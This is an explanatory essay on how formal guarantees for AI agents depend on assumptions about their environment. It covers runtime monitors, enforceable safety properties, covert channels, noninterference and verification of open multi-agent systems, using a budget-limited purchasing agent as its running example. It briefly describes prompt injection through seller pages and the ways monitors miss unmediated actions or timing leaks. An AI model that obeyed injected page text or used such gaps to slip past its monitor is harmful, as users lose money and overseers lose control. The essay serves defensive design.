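# Guarantees for AI agents that act on the web, among other agents and among people

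## What it means for a guarantee to depend on an environment

A guarantee for an AI agent is a claim, backed by a proof or measurements, that the agent will behave in a certain way, such as never spending more than its budget or never sending a private file to a stranger. Every such claim depends on assumptions about the environment in which the agent runs. For the software in a disk controller, those assumptions are few, and engineers can check most of them. An agent that shops on live websites, deals with other people's software and takes orders from a person runs in a far less orderly environment. The value of a guarantee there depends on how well its assumptions match that environment.

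### Agents, tools and environments

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when other software carries out what it writes. The designer gives the model a list of tools, which are functions it may call, such as "read this page" or "cancel this reservation". The model writes a call with its arguments, the surrounding software runs it and returns the result as text, and this repeats until the task ends.

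*Soteria* (2026), a system that checks the plans and actions of AI agents, formally defines an agent as a language model, a set of tools, the state of an external environment, and a set of specifications of correct behaviour. A run is a sequence of tool calls, each with its arguments and result. Each call reads the environment or changes its state. The run counts as useful if a task-specific condition holds at the end, for example that the reservation is gone and the customer has the correct refund.

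The environment is everything outside the agent that its actions affect or that supplies its inputs. It includes websites, databases, sellers, other agents and the user. Whether an action is right or wrong depends largely on the environment. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a checker for tool calls, distinguishes whether a call is well formed from whether it is permissible, because permissibility can depend on the shop's records, on earlier actions, and on what the user has seen and authorised. For example, a refund call with valid arguments is still a mistake if the shop has already issued the refund.

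In *Soteria*'s definition, only the agent's own tool calls change the environment, so any guarantee proved from that definition depends on this assumption. The assumption is reasonable for a reservation database that nobody else is using, but it is false for a shop on the web, where the price can rise after the agent reads it and before it pays.

### Assumption, system, guarantee

An environment-relative guarantee is a claim that a system M satisfies a property G, which its builders want, in every environment that satisfies an assumption A. This claim is an implication, so it holds trivially for any environment that violates A, whether or not M satisfies G there. Running M in such an environment therefore cannot refute the proof, but the proof no longer gives a reason to expect G. The property may still hold, by luck or for some other reason.

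Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, give a version that keeps the mathematical model apart from the real thing. They write about cyber-physical systems, machines such as cars and drones in which software controls physical equipment. Let m be the designers' model, x the data they used at design time, w the real machine and e the conditions it meets in operation. Then:

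(m, x satisfy Ĝ) and (w, e, m, x satisfy A) ⇒ (w, e satisfy G)

Here Ĝ is the guarantee about the model, and G is the guarantee about the machine in the world. A mathematical proof can establish the first condition, but establishing the second requires facts about the world, which further proofs about the model can't supply.

Li and colleagues require the assumption A to be both satisfiable and falsifiable. They rejected statements such as "we assume the environment behaves reasonably" because nobody could say what would count as a violation. If no environment can satisfy A, every theorem that depends on A is trivially true and useless. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) excludes this case by defining an environment assumption as a non-empty set of environment strategies, where a strategy is a complete rule for how the environment responds to the agent. An assumption can also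 contain the conclusion it is meant to support. For example, "assume the agent never overspends" proves a budget theorem in one line. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) rules this out by requiring that some environment be able to satisfy the assumption without restricting the system's own outputs.

Of two legitimate assumptions, the weaker is the one that more environments satisfy, and it makes the guarantee more valuable. *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* points out that developers cannot discharge an assumption about the environment until the environment is fixed, so a proof made before deployment needs a check on the environment afterwards. The web is never fixed in this sense, because sellers join it and pages change while the agent is working.

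### The search robot

An example from *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2014) shows where assumptions about the environment enter a guarantee. A robot searches for a survivor in a collapsed building, represented as a three-by-three grid of squares. The robot's decision program stores "beliefs", a technical term for entries such as "I am at square (0, 1)" or "there is a human here". The program picks an unchecked square, sends the robot there, and repeats until the sensors report a human or every square is marked "empty".

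Dennis and colleagues verified this program by model checking, a method in which a tool works through every possible execution of a program and tests a logical property on each. Sensor reports come from outside the program, so whenever the robot asked for one the tool tried both answers, human and no human. One of the properties they proved reads:

□¬B human ⇒ for every square (x, y): ◇B at(x, y)

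The box means "at all future moments", the diamond means "at some future moment", and B means "the robot believes". Either the robot eventually believes it sees the human, or it eventually believes it has been in every square.

This theorem assumes almost nothing about the building, and for the same reason it gives almost no information about the building. A robot with a dead camera and a jammed wheel, whose software goes on recording moves that never happen, satisfies it. Dennis and colleagues are open about this: their guarantees concern the system's decisions and leave out its external effects. To reach the survivor they add three assumptions:

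- The robot believes it sees the human if and only if the two are in the same square.
- The robot believes it is in a square if and only if it is in that square.
- The human stays in one square.

The model-checked property and the assumptions together imply that the robot will find the human. Suppose the robot never believes it sees the human. The model-checked property then guarantees that at some moment it will believe it is in the human's square. The second assumption implies that it really is there, and the third that the human is there too. The first assumption then implies that the robot believes it sees the human, which contradicts the supposition. So at some moment the robot does believe it sees the human, and that belief is true by the first assumption.

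Without the third assumption the proof fails, because a survivor who crawls about might always be in a square the robot has just left. An engineer can test a camera and a motor on a bench, but can't test there whether an injured person will lie still. When Dennis and colleagues add a second robot to lift the rubble, they must also assume that every message from the searcher reaches the lifter.

The method's proponents regard the split between decisions and effects as a merit, because a detailed model of the building would also contain assumptions, buried in code where users, and perhaps the modellers, would overlook them. That is a good argument for stating assumptions separately, but it does not make the belief-level theorem any stronger. The theorem is weakest where other parties supply the agent's beliefs. For example, a shopping agent that never knowingly overpays can still overpay if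 a page misstates the price.

### When the assumption is false

*Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018) describes a case in which a false assumption causes a crash. A cruise-control agent receives four inputs, which tell it whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking and whether the driver is accelerating. The goal was to prove that the car always either comes to believe that conditions are safe or brakes. With every combination of inputs allowed, model checking went through 949 states and took about 19 minutes. Assuming that the driver accelerates only when it is safe and never presses both pedals at once reduced this to 355 states and under five minutes.

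Ferrando and colleagues next changed the program so that the driver could overrule it, as many people think a driver should be able to. The property is then false in general, since a driver who keeps accelerating in danger prevents the car from ever braking, but it is still true under the assumption about the driver. When they ran the program in a simulated motorway and accelerated in unsafe conditions, the car crashed, even though the proof contained no error. A monitor running beside the agent logged the broken assumption at the moment of the unsafe acceleration, which identifies the cause but would not by itself have stopped the car. Ferrando and colleagues propose that after deployment such an alarm should hand control to a human or a failsafe system.

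At first the assumption only made the proof easier, but later the proof was impossible without it. People who have to deliver a proof will always be tempted to add assumptions like this.

Purely digital systems fail in the same way. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems that keep data consistent across several machines and have machine-checked proofs. In more than eight months, they found 16 bugs, all caused by false assumptions and mostly located where proved code meets unproved code. They found none in the proved protocols. One server relied on the operating system to deliver a client's whole request in a single read, and crashed when a request arrived in pieces. Another system assumed the network was reliable but sent its updates by a method that can lose packets, so one lost packet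 could permanently hide an update from some clients.

Three research prototypes are a small sample, but a case from April 2026 follows the same pattern. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* concerns a compression library with a proof, in the proof language Lean, that decompression exactly reverses compression for inputs under a gigabyte. An AI agent ran the library about 105 million times on generated and malformed inputs. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find one in Lean's runtime, which every Lean proof assumes is correct, and a crash in a file parser that nobody had verified. These results are encouraging for proof as a technique, but the assumptions concerned networks, operating systems and runtimes, which engineers can document and test, whereas a seller on the internet comes with no such documentation.

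### Modelling the environment

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) lists environment modelling first among five obstacles to proving AI systems correct. A verification tool needs a model of the system, a model of the environment and a property to check. In the field's older successes, such as verifying device drivers, the system and environment meet at a well-defined interface. The modeller can therefore let the environment do anything the interface permits, including things that never happen. If the property is proved for this model, it also holds in the real environment.

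For a car in rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to list the relevant variables, so the model may omit the one that matters. A model that allows a wide range of behaviour will also include drivers who swerve into the car from every side. No controller is safe against them, so the tool reports many failures that would never occur. If the modeller restricts the model to remove these failures, each restriction is an assumption like the one about the driver's pedal. Proposals to guarantee safe AI by proofs against a mathematical model of the world have the same difficulty.

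Seshia and colleagues suggest starting instead from the system and computing conditions on the environment that are enough for the system to meet its specification. The conditions should be as weak as possible, so that they hold in many environments, and simple enough for the system to check as it runs. These aims conflict, and Seshia and colleagues accept that stronger conditions may be needed if the weakest ones are too complicated to monitor.

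*Introspective Environment Modeling* (Seshia, 2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that travels at 20 metres per second beside a lane of slow traffic and needs 40 metres, or two seconds, to stop. Any of five cars in the slow lane might pull out. With normal lane and car widths, the self-driving car can avoid a collision if the nearest of them moves sideways at less than 1 metre per second and the next at less than 0.5. The other three are beyond the braking distance, so the car can avoid them however they move. The car can measure both speeds every few milliseconds, and it doesn't need a model of what the other drivers intend.

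Seshia adds that the assumption must fail detectably, and well before the guarantee does, so that the system has time to fall back on something safer. The car has two seconds to do this. The requirement matters a great deal for agents that spend money, because a payment often has no such margin. If the assumption is that a seller described a laptop honestly, the buyer may not discover a problem until the laptop arrives. Seshia also distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty: about the parameters of a known environment, about how known things in it behave, and about which things are in it. Statistical estimation deals with the first. The other two are much harder, and a web agent faces both.

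*Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* shows that in some situations no unique weakest assumption exists, and that in others finding one is NP-hard, so the time needed can become impractical as the problem grows. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) computes a weakest assumption for a system in which a neural network interprets sensor readings. The system meets its specification exactly when the network's outputs satisfy this assumption. Proving that they do is infeasible because the network is too complex and the sensor and its surroundings are too hard to model. The method therefore monitors the outputs during operation.

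Researchers state fewer assumptions about people than about any other part of the environment. Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024 and tagged each by subject. Of the tags, 53.8% were for the designers' own model and its components, 7.1% for the environment and other agents, and less than 6% for human behaviour. The survey left out research on human-machine interaction, so the last figure is probably too low for the field as a whole.

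### A purchasing agent

A user might ask an agent to buy a used laptop for at most $600. The agent would read shop pages and email, bargain with the sellers' own agents, ask the user to approve its choice, and pay. Most of this already happens in ordinary commerce. According to PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026), agents can now fill a grocery cart and pay for it, and Walmart planned a November launch of profiles that let customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200, or approve every order.

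The user wants to spend no more than $600, on a laptop they knowingly chose and that matches its description. A proof that the agent delivers this would need at least six assumptions:

1. **Money leaves only through the pay tool.** If the agent also controls a browser that stores the user's card, it can pay at a shop's checkout, and a check on the pay tool will miss it.
2. **Payments stay within budget.** Two payments of $400 each pass a limit of $600 per payment and together break the budget.
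3. **Sellers' agents follow the bargaining protocol, however many there are.** One that accepts an offer and backs out once its rivals have left violates this.
4. **Sellers say what they believe.** A seller who knows the battery is failing and writes "like new" can obey every rule of the protocol.
5. **No page contains text that changes the agent's goal.** The user's request and a seller's page both reach the model as text, and a page can include an order to buy from this shop at any price. When a model treats such text as an instruction, researchers speak of prompt injection.
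6. **The user reads what they approve.** Someone who taps "approve" without looking has approved nothing in particular.

The second item is both a guarantee and an assumption. Whoever builds the pay tool has to establish it, and someone reasoning about whether the user can still pay the rent takes it as a premise. Large proofs are usually chains of this kind, in which one component's guarantee G is the next component's assumption A.

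The six also do not fail independently. A user who reads carefully may catch an order that an injected instruction produced, but if the agent writes the approval request, the same instruction can distort what the user reads. Careful reading also does not protect the user from a plausible lie about a battery.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses a similar problem. According to its documentation, existing payment systems assume that a human is clicking "buy" on a trusted website, and a purchase by an autonomous agent breaks that assumption. In AP2, an agent acts for the shopper, and the merchant may be an agent too. The specification treats any agent as a potential attacker, so it adds tamper-evident mechanisms to the messages. These can reveal that somebody altered a seller's offer, but not that the offer was dishonest to begin with.

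Engineers can enforce some assumptions by building something that makes them true whatever the model or anyone else does. For example, a program in a sandbox with no network connection can't contact an outside server. Enforcement still depends on the enforcing software, as the bug in Lean's runtime illustrates, but it replaces a broad assumption about the world with a narrow one about a piece of code. When people can't enforce an assumption, they can sometimes test it, as they would test a robot's camera, and get an estimate that holds for conditions like those of the test. Some assumptions, such as that an environment "behaves reasonably", can be neither enforced nor tested because nobody knows how to state them precisely enough to tell whether a given run violates them.

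The evidence differs accordingly. Theorems establish what an interface can enforce and what follows from assumptions about other agents, and machine-checked proofs extend such results to implemented software. Controlled experiments measure what a restricted interface prevents and how much it reduces task completion. Tests in stand-in environments, such as copied websites or simulated users, let researchers repeat a situation many times, but they require the further assumption that the stand-in resembles the original. Observation of deployed agents does not require that assumption, but it covers only the situations that arose, and the records seldom show which assumptions held at the time.

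## Theory: which assumptions an interface can enforce

Since the 1970s, computer scientists have studied what an interface can enforce, originally for programs that people wanted to run without trusting them. Most of their results don't depend on how a program chooses its actions, so they apply equally to AI agents.

### Confinement and complete mediation

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who gives data to a service, a program that someone else owns. Access controls can keep the service away from the customer's other files, but the service may still do its job badly or pass the data to its owner. Bad work leaves evidence that the customer can use to claim compensation, but a leak usually leaves no sign. Lampson calls the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

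A service can leak data in many ways. It can write the data to a file that the service's owner can read, or encode it in the bill, since the owner must get a copy. Even permission to read a file may be enough if the system refuses to open a file for writing while another program is reading it. The owner's program can then test whether the service has the file open, and so receive one bit at a time. The service can also vary how heavily it uses the processor and the disk, which changes the speed of the whole machine, and another program can measure that change. Lampson calls a route of this last kind, which nobody intended for communication, a covert channel.

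Total isolation would solve the problem, but Lampson calls it impractical, and an agent that has to bargain with sellers can't work in isolation at all. Lampson proposes instead that the system should block leaks through storage and the customer should determine what goes into the other channels. For example, the customer could compute the bill from published prices, as companies do with purchase orders. To mask a covert channel, the system might have to slow the service down or generate spurious disk traffic. According to lecture notes from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 reply that storage and billing channels can be closed with little overhead, but that closing covert channels reduces performance unreasonably. Lampson also doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. A proof of confinement therefore has to assume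 that its list of channels is complete.

In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, described the same difficulty more generally. Preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement, so a proof has to anticipate every possible threat. Nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws, so Saltzer and Schroeder offered design principles instead. One is complete mediation, which requires a check on every access to every object, including during start-up, crash recovery and maintenance. Another is least privilege, which limits every program and user to the permissions the job needs. They also recommended listing what is permitted rather than what is forbidden, because a mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate, which people soon notice, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions can let an attack through unnoticed.

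For the purchasing agent, complete mediation means money can leave only through the pay tool. Least privilege makes this much easier to achieve, because if the agent has five tools and no browser, there are only five routes to check.

### What a monitor can enforce by halting

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider proved that a monitor whose only response to a violation is to halt the program can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that something bad never happens. The monitor receives each action just before it happens and has no information about what the program will do later or might have done instead.

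Let a run σ be a finite or infinite sequence of actions, and let P(σ) mean that σ obeys the rule. The argument has three steps:

- The monitor has only one run to examine, so the rule must be a condition that each run passes or fails by itself.
- Suppose that the run so far, τ, breaks the rule. The program might stop at this point, so the monitor can't let τ happen in the hope that later actions will repair it. For the monitor to enforce the rule without blocking any acceptable run, repair must be impossible: if P(τ) is false, then P(τσ) is false for every continuation σ.
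- The monitor must reject a bad run after finitely many actions. So if P(σ) is false, then P(σ[..i]) is false for some i, where σ[..i] is the first i actions of σ.

Together, these conditions imply that every bad run has a finite beginning that no continuation can make acceptable, which is the definition of a safety property. One of Schneider's examples is the rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. To enforce this rule, the monitor needs one bit of memory to record whether the program has read a file.

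Safety properties are convenient because two monitors used together enforce both of their rules. Removing possible runs from a system also never breaks a safety property, so a builder who can't check the intended rule can enforce a stricter one instead. However, a stricter rule may also block harmless runs, and the strictest rule blocks everything. For example, an agent that does nothing never overspends, so a proof that an agent asked to buy a laptop stays within budget gives no reason to expect that it will buy one.

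The monitor depends on the assumptions that it can stop the program, that the program can't tamper with it, and that its input is correct and complete. The rule against sending after reading works only if "send" covers every way to send a message, and Schneider warns that some of these may be hidden deep inside the system. A monitor can't check this, because an action that bypasses it never appears in its input. Any guarantee that rests on a monitor therefore assumes complete mediation, which the builder has to establish separately.

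### Suppressing and inserting actions

Many real monitors do more than halt a program. In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) studied monitors that can also suppress an action or insert one that the program never attempted. They found that even with these powers, a monitor can enforce only safety properties if the program may attempt any sequence of actions and the monitor must let each acceptable action through before it processes the next. Language-model agents are close to this case, since a model can write any tool call at any time and often needs the result of one call before it can choose the next.

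A monitor can enforce more rules if it can delay actions. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker consider a monitor that withholds actions while reporting to the program that they have succeeded, then releases them once the withheld sequence obeys the rule. This monitor can enforce what they call infinite renewal properties, provided that an algorithm can check whether a finite run obeys the rule and that doing nothing obeys it. A rule is an infinite renewal property if an infinite run obeys it exactly when infinitely many of the run's finite beginnings obey it. These properties include all safety properties, as well as rules about transactions that a run may break partway through a transaction and satisfy again at the end.

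Suppose the purchasing agent must record each payment in the user's accounts before it does anything else. A run that stops between the payment and the record breaks this rule, but adding the record repairs it, so the rule is not a safety property. A monitor can enforce it by holding the payment until the agent writes the record, then releasing both. This fails if the record must include a receipt number from the bank, because the monitor can't supply a receipt for a payment that hasn't happened. In a similar example from Ligatti and colleagues, a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then block the email. Delay is therefore much more useful for actions that stay on the user's side, such as edits to a file, than for actions that need an answer from an outside party.

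### Actions that a monitor can only observe

Some safety properties cannot be enforced by any monitor. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody waits longer than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property because any violation becomes apparent in finite time. But a monitor cannot prevent the violation by halting the program, since time keeps passing. If the rule counts program steps instead of seconds, a monitor can enforce it by halting the program.

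In 2012 Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, built a theory around this difference. They divide actions into controllable ones, which the monitor can prevent, and ones that it can only observe. They compare two rules:

- **After a failure, nobody may log in for at least three time units.** The monitor can't prevent the failure or the ticking of the clock, but it can refuse logins until enough time has passed. This rule is enforceable.
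- **A delivery must follow every request within three time units.** Suppose that a request arrives and the clock ticks three times without a delivery. The run still obeys the rule. The fourth tick breaks it, and the monitor can't prevent a tick. This rule is unenforceable, although it is a safety property.

Basin and colleagues prove that a rule is enforceable if and only if it meets three conditions. First, every run that breaks the rule must have a finite beginning that no continuation can repair and that does not end in an only-observable action. Second, an algorithm must be able to decide whether a finite run is the beginning of some acceptable run. Third, doing nothing must obey the rule. If a rule is written as a finite-state machine, designers can use an algorithm to decide whether it is enforceable before they build anything, though the problem is PSPACE-complete, so large rules may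 take impractically long. No algorithm can decide this for all rules written as machines with an unbounded stack.

The monitor can at best observe what a website, a stranger or the user does. It can stop the agent from opening a page, but it can't control what the page contains. It can record that the user tapped "approve", but not whether the user read the order first. It can't observe at all whether a seller knows that a battery is failing. An interface therefore can't ensure that sellers are honest, that pages are free of injected instructions or that users are careful. It can limit the damage when these assumptions fail, for example by blocking all payments once the agent has opened a page from an unknown site.

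### A monitor for the $600 budget

Two of the assumptions in the purchasing example concern the agent's own actions: money leaves only through the pay tool, and payments stay within the budget. Let the run so far be a₁, a₂, …, aₙ. The assumptions become these checks:

- For every i ≤ n, if aᵢ moves money, then aᵢ is a call to the pay tool.
- amount(a₁) + … + amount(aₙ) ≤ 600, where the amount is positive for a payment and zero for any other action.

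The monitor stores one number, the total spent, which starts at zero. It allows a payment of x dollars only if x is positive and the total plus x is at most 600, and then adds x to the total. If x could be negative, a call to pay minus $400 would free another $400 of budget.

The monitor in this example blocks a forbidden action and lets the agent try something else. Schneider shows that giving monitors this option, in addition to halting, does not change which rules they can enforce.

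| Attempted action | Total before | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Open seller A's page | $0 | Allow |
| Pay seller A $400 for a laptop | $0 | Allow |
| Submit seller B's checkout form for $150, with a saved card | $400 | Refuse, because the form moves money outside the pay tool |
| Pay seller B $400 for another laptop | $400 | Refuse, because the total would be $800 |
| Pay seller A $30 for shipping | $400 | Allow; the total is now $430 |

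The monitor can refuse a checkout form only if the form passes through it and it recognises the form as a payment. Recognising every checkout form on the web is hard, so it is safer to give the browser no saved card and no logged-in shop accounts. Then a form the monitor misses still can't be used to spend money. The builder establishes the assumption mostly by least privilege, with the monitor as a backup.

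The budget check also depends on what the pay tool does. If it transfers an exact sum, the monitor controls the amount. If it gives the seller a card number, the seller chooses how much to charge and when, so the monitor can only observe the charges. A single-use card with a fixed limit solves this if the bank enforces the limit.

Refunds raise a similar problem. A user might want the budget to count spending after refunds, so that a $400 refund from seller A lets the agent pay $400 to seller B. If the bank later reverses A's refund, the user has spent $800, and a monitor had no agent action to block at that moment. Ignoring refunds avoids this but means refusing some purchases that the user could afford.

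The user also wants the seller to deliver the laptop eventually, but this rule does not fit the scheme. However long the user has waited, the laptop might still arrive tomorrow, so no finite run breaks the rule. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) classifies guaranteed service as a liveness property, meaning that every finite run has some continuation that satisfies it. A 14-day deadline would turn the rule into a safety property, but the monitor could only observe the deadline passing without a delivery, not prevent it. The monitor cannot insert a delivery because it does not have the laptop. Withholding the payment until the laptop arrives fails if the seller ships only after payment.

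An escrow account changes which actions the monitor controls. The agent pays the $430 into the account, and the monitor blocks its release to the seller until a courier reports delivery. "No release before a delivery report" is a safety property, and the release is a controllable action, so a monitor can enforce it. The seller may still never ship, but then does not get the money. The arrangement assumes that the courier's report is true, and it does not protect against a seller who ships the wrong item.

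### Why secrecy is not a safety property

The user probably doesn't want sellers to know about the $600 limit. Suppose the agent opens with an offer of $450 when the limit is $600, and $650 when the limit is $900. Neither message mentions a limit, so a monitor that checks either one would detect nothing wrong. But a seller who knows how the agent bargains can work out the limit from the offer. Detecting the leak requires comparing two runs with different limits, and only one of them takes place.

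Noninterference, a formal version of secrecy, requires this comparison. Removing a system's secret inputs must not change anything an outsider observes. Clarkson and Schneider represent a system as the set of all its possible runs. For every run in the set, noninterference requires the set to contain another run with no secret inputs and the same public events. A run therefore can't satisfy or violate noninterference on its own. Clarkson and Schneider call requirements on sets of runs hyperproperties.

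They give an example that shows why no rule about single runs can replace such a requirement. A system outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit h, and nothing determines which of the three it picks. The possible outputs are the same whatever h is, so the system meets the requirement that they be independent of the secret. Removing some of its runs can leave a system that always outputs h, and so always reveals the secret. Any rule about single runs that accepted the original system must also accept this one, because the original already included all its runs. The example also shows that a monitor can create a leak by removing runs. If a monitor halts an agent only when a secret file contains a certain word, anyone who notices that the agent has stopped learns something about the file.

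Two finite runs are enough to prove a violation of some forms of secrecy. One such form requires that runs which look the same to an outsider at the start continue to look the same. Someone with the program's code can combine two copies of the program and check a safety property of the pair, a technique called self-composition. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys methods for specifying, verifying and monitoring such requirements. These methods are of limited use to a monitor attached to one live negotiation, because it has no second run to compare.

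Information-flow control avoids comparing runs by enforcing a stricter rule on each run. It labels data by source and permitted readers, and blocks actions that would violate those labels. Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent information flow actually enforce a rule that is sufficient but not necessary to prevent it. In the purchasing example, the monitor could block all messages to sellers once the model has read the limit, because anything the model writes afterwards might depend on it. This rule is a safety property and is easy to check, but it also blocks a harmless question about the keyboard.

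A less restrictive design gives the limit only to the pay tool and leaves the bargaining to a model that has never read it. If the agent agrees to $610 and the payment fails, but a second attempt at $595 succeeds, the seller can still estimate the limit closely. Full noninterference would prevent this, but only by keeping the limit from affecting anything the seller can observe, including whether the purchase goes through. As with Lampson's bill, the realistic aim is to restrict how much information the channel can carry.

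Label checks can also miss leaks, because they are stricter than noninterference only for the channels they cover. The notes from Purdue University compare noninterference with the Bell-LaPadula model, a set of access rules that stop programs from reading data above their clearance or writing it to a lower level. These rules forbid a user with low clearance to copy one secret file to another, which noninterference allows because the user learns nothing from it, but they do not stop covert channels. For example, an agent that answers faster when an offer is far below the user's limit could pass every label check and still reveal the limit through its timing.

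## Theory: proofs about populations of unknown size

The user in the purchasing example relies on the sellers' agents to follow the bargaining protocol, however many of them there are. A monitor on the buyer's agent can't ensure that they do, so a proof that depends on their compliance has to include the sellers. The model checking that Dennis and colleagues applied to the search robot needs a complete list of the system's parts, which a marketplace doesn't have because sellers come and go.

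Checking a few typical population sizes isn't enough, because a property can hold for one participant and fail for two. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (Felli, Gianola and Montali, 2020) describes a robot cannon guarding a position that attackers can reach only through waypoint A or waypoint B. The cannon keeps an electromagnetic pulse on A, which stops robots from going there, and fires at any robots that reach B. Each shot always hits at least one robot, so a lone attacker never gets through. If two arrive at B together, the shot may hit only one, and the other can reach the guarded position.

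### Cutoffs

The simpler case is a population whose size is unknown but stays the same throughout a run. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2013) studies such systems when all agents follow one agent template, a formal description of what an agent may do in each state and which state each action leads to. At every step, either one agent acts alone or all of them take the same action together.

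In their example, robots move forward in step, each on its own track and with a position sensor that can be wrong by one. A robot halts when its sensor reads 3 or more, and the goal region is positions 2 to 4. One property is that a robot that halts "knows" every other robot is in the goal region. Here, an agent "knows" a fact if the fact is true in every reachable state of the system in which the agent's own state is the same as it is now.

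The number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of robots. With 90 robots, an ordinary model checker had not finished building the model after an hour, and a successful check of 90 robots would not have covered 91. Kouvaros and Lomuscio avoid both problems by using a cutoff, a number of agents such that a property that holds for every system up to that size also holds for all larger systems. They prove that in their class of systems the smallest cutoff is the number of agents the property refers to. The property above refers to two robots, so checking a system of two is enough, and their tool did this in under 0.1 seconds.

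The proof compares a system of k agents, the ones the property refers to, with a larger system of n:

- Take any run of the larger system and delete the other agents. An agent's state depends only on its own actions, so the remainder is a valid run of the smaller system. Any violation in the larger system therefore also occurs in the smaller one.
- Take any run of the smaller system and add agents that copy agent 1 step by step. They are ready for a joint action whenever agent 1 is, so they never hold up the others. Any violation in the smaller system therefore also occurs in the larger one.

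The copying takes extra steps, so the proof works only for properties that don't depend on the number of steps. Kouvaros and Lomuscio therefore leave the "next step" operator out of their logic, since formulas containing it could be used to count the agents.

This cutoff is small because the robots barely affect one another. Sellers competing for one buyer affect one another more, and some systems with more interaction have no cutoff.

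### Agents that join and leave

*Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2019) lets the population change during a run. Its model, an open interpreted system, consists of an agent template, an environment, and a list of the facts that are true in each of the template's states. "Environment" has a narrower meaning here than in the rest of the discussion. It is the one part of the system that doesn't follow the template, such as the server that runs a marketplace.

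The template has five parts:

- a set L of local states
- an initial state ι
- a set Act of actions
- a protocol P, which lists the actions an agent may choose in each state
- a transition function t, which gives the agent's next state

An agent's next state is t(l, a, X, a_E), where l is its current state, a is its action, X is the set of actions that the other agents perform and a_E is the environment's action. Because X is a set, the next state can depend on whether any other agent performed a given action, but not on which agents did or how many. The environment has its own states, actions, protocol and transition function, and it also receives the agents' actions only as a set.

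A global state lists the local state and identity number of every agent present, along with the state of the environment. The system starts with no agents and can change in three ways:

- The environment and all the agents present act at once, and each moves to its next state.
- An agent joins in state ι, with an identity number that no earlier agent has had.
- An agent leaves, and its entry disappears from the global state.

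Agents can join or leave at any moment. If newcomers should take part only from a certain point, the designer can require them to perform a special joint action first. Properties start with a phrase such as "for all agents i and j" and then state what must be true in every run, including what the agents know.

### Why no general algorithm exists

Kouvaros and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide, for every open interpreted system and every property in their logic, whether the system satisfies the property. Their proof uses agents as the memory of a lossy counter machine. A counter machine is a program with a fixed set of control states and a few counters, each able to hold any whole number from zero up. In a lossy one, the counters can also drop at any moment without an instruction.

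The encoding works as follows:

- The environment's state represents the machine's control state.
- The value of a counter is the number of agents in the local state reserved for that counter.
- To add one to a counter, the environment performs a joint action with an agent that isn't storing anything yet. If there is no such agent, it waits for one to join.
- When an agent leaves, its counter drops by one. This reproduces the machine's spontaneous losses.

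At the start, the environment adds an arbitrary amount to each counter and then moves to an arbitrary control state, so the runs cover every possible starting point. The logic can then express that the machine always halts from every starting point. Earlier work had proved that no algorithm can decide whether this holds for all lossy counter machines. An algorithm for open systems would decide it, so no algorithm for open systems exists.

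The theorem does not rule out methods that work on some systems. *Finite Abstractions for the Verification of Epistemic Properties in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Belardinelli, Grossi and Lomuscio, 2015) had shown that an open system has an equivalent finite model under specific conditions. Kouvaros and colleagues instead look for restrictions that practical systems might meet, and implement the resulting methods in a tool, MCMAS-OP.

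### Collective systems

In a collective system, an agent's next state doesn't depend on whether any other agent performed the same action as it did:

t(l, a, X ∪ {a}, a_E) = t(l, a, X, a_E)

As a result, only the set of actions performed in a round matters. If three agents perform a, b and a, they all react to the set {a, b}. Some protocols that robot swarms use to agree on a course of action work this way. The rule "take the item if nobody else claims it" doesn't, because a claimant has to react differently when another agent makes the same claim.

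For collective systems, an algorithm can decide every property in the logic. The proof replaces the changing population with a fixed one by adding two states to the template, "wait" and "dead". An agent in "wait" has not joined yet, and it can do nothing or join, which takes it to ι. An agent in "dead" has left and can only do nothing. In every original state, the agent gains the action "leave", which takes it to "dead".

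Suppose some run of the open system violates a property. The model allows only finitely many agents to join in any one run, so let n be their number. A fixed system of n modified agents can reproduce the run by keeping each agent in "wait" until its counterpart joins and moving it to "dead" when its counterpart leaves. Runs of the fixed system can also be translated back into runs of the open system. The open system therefore satisfies the property exactly when the modified system satisfies it for every fixed n, and an earlier algorithm for robot swarms can decide whether it does.

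Kouvaros and colleagues tested this on robots that move along a track of length four, with sensors that can be wrong by one position. The tool confirmed three properties for any number of robots, for example that a halted robot is in the goal region. Building the model, which had 1.49 million reachable states, took 30 seconds.

### Systems with one action at a time

Kouvaros and colleagues also study interleaved systems, in which only one action happens at a time. A single agent may perform the action, alone or with the environment, or all the agents may perform it with the environment. This class includes protocols in which a controller deals with one participant while the others wait. The undecidability proof still applies to this class, so they can offer only a procedure that sometimes gives no answer.

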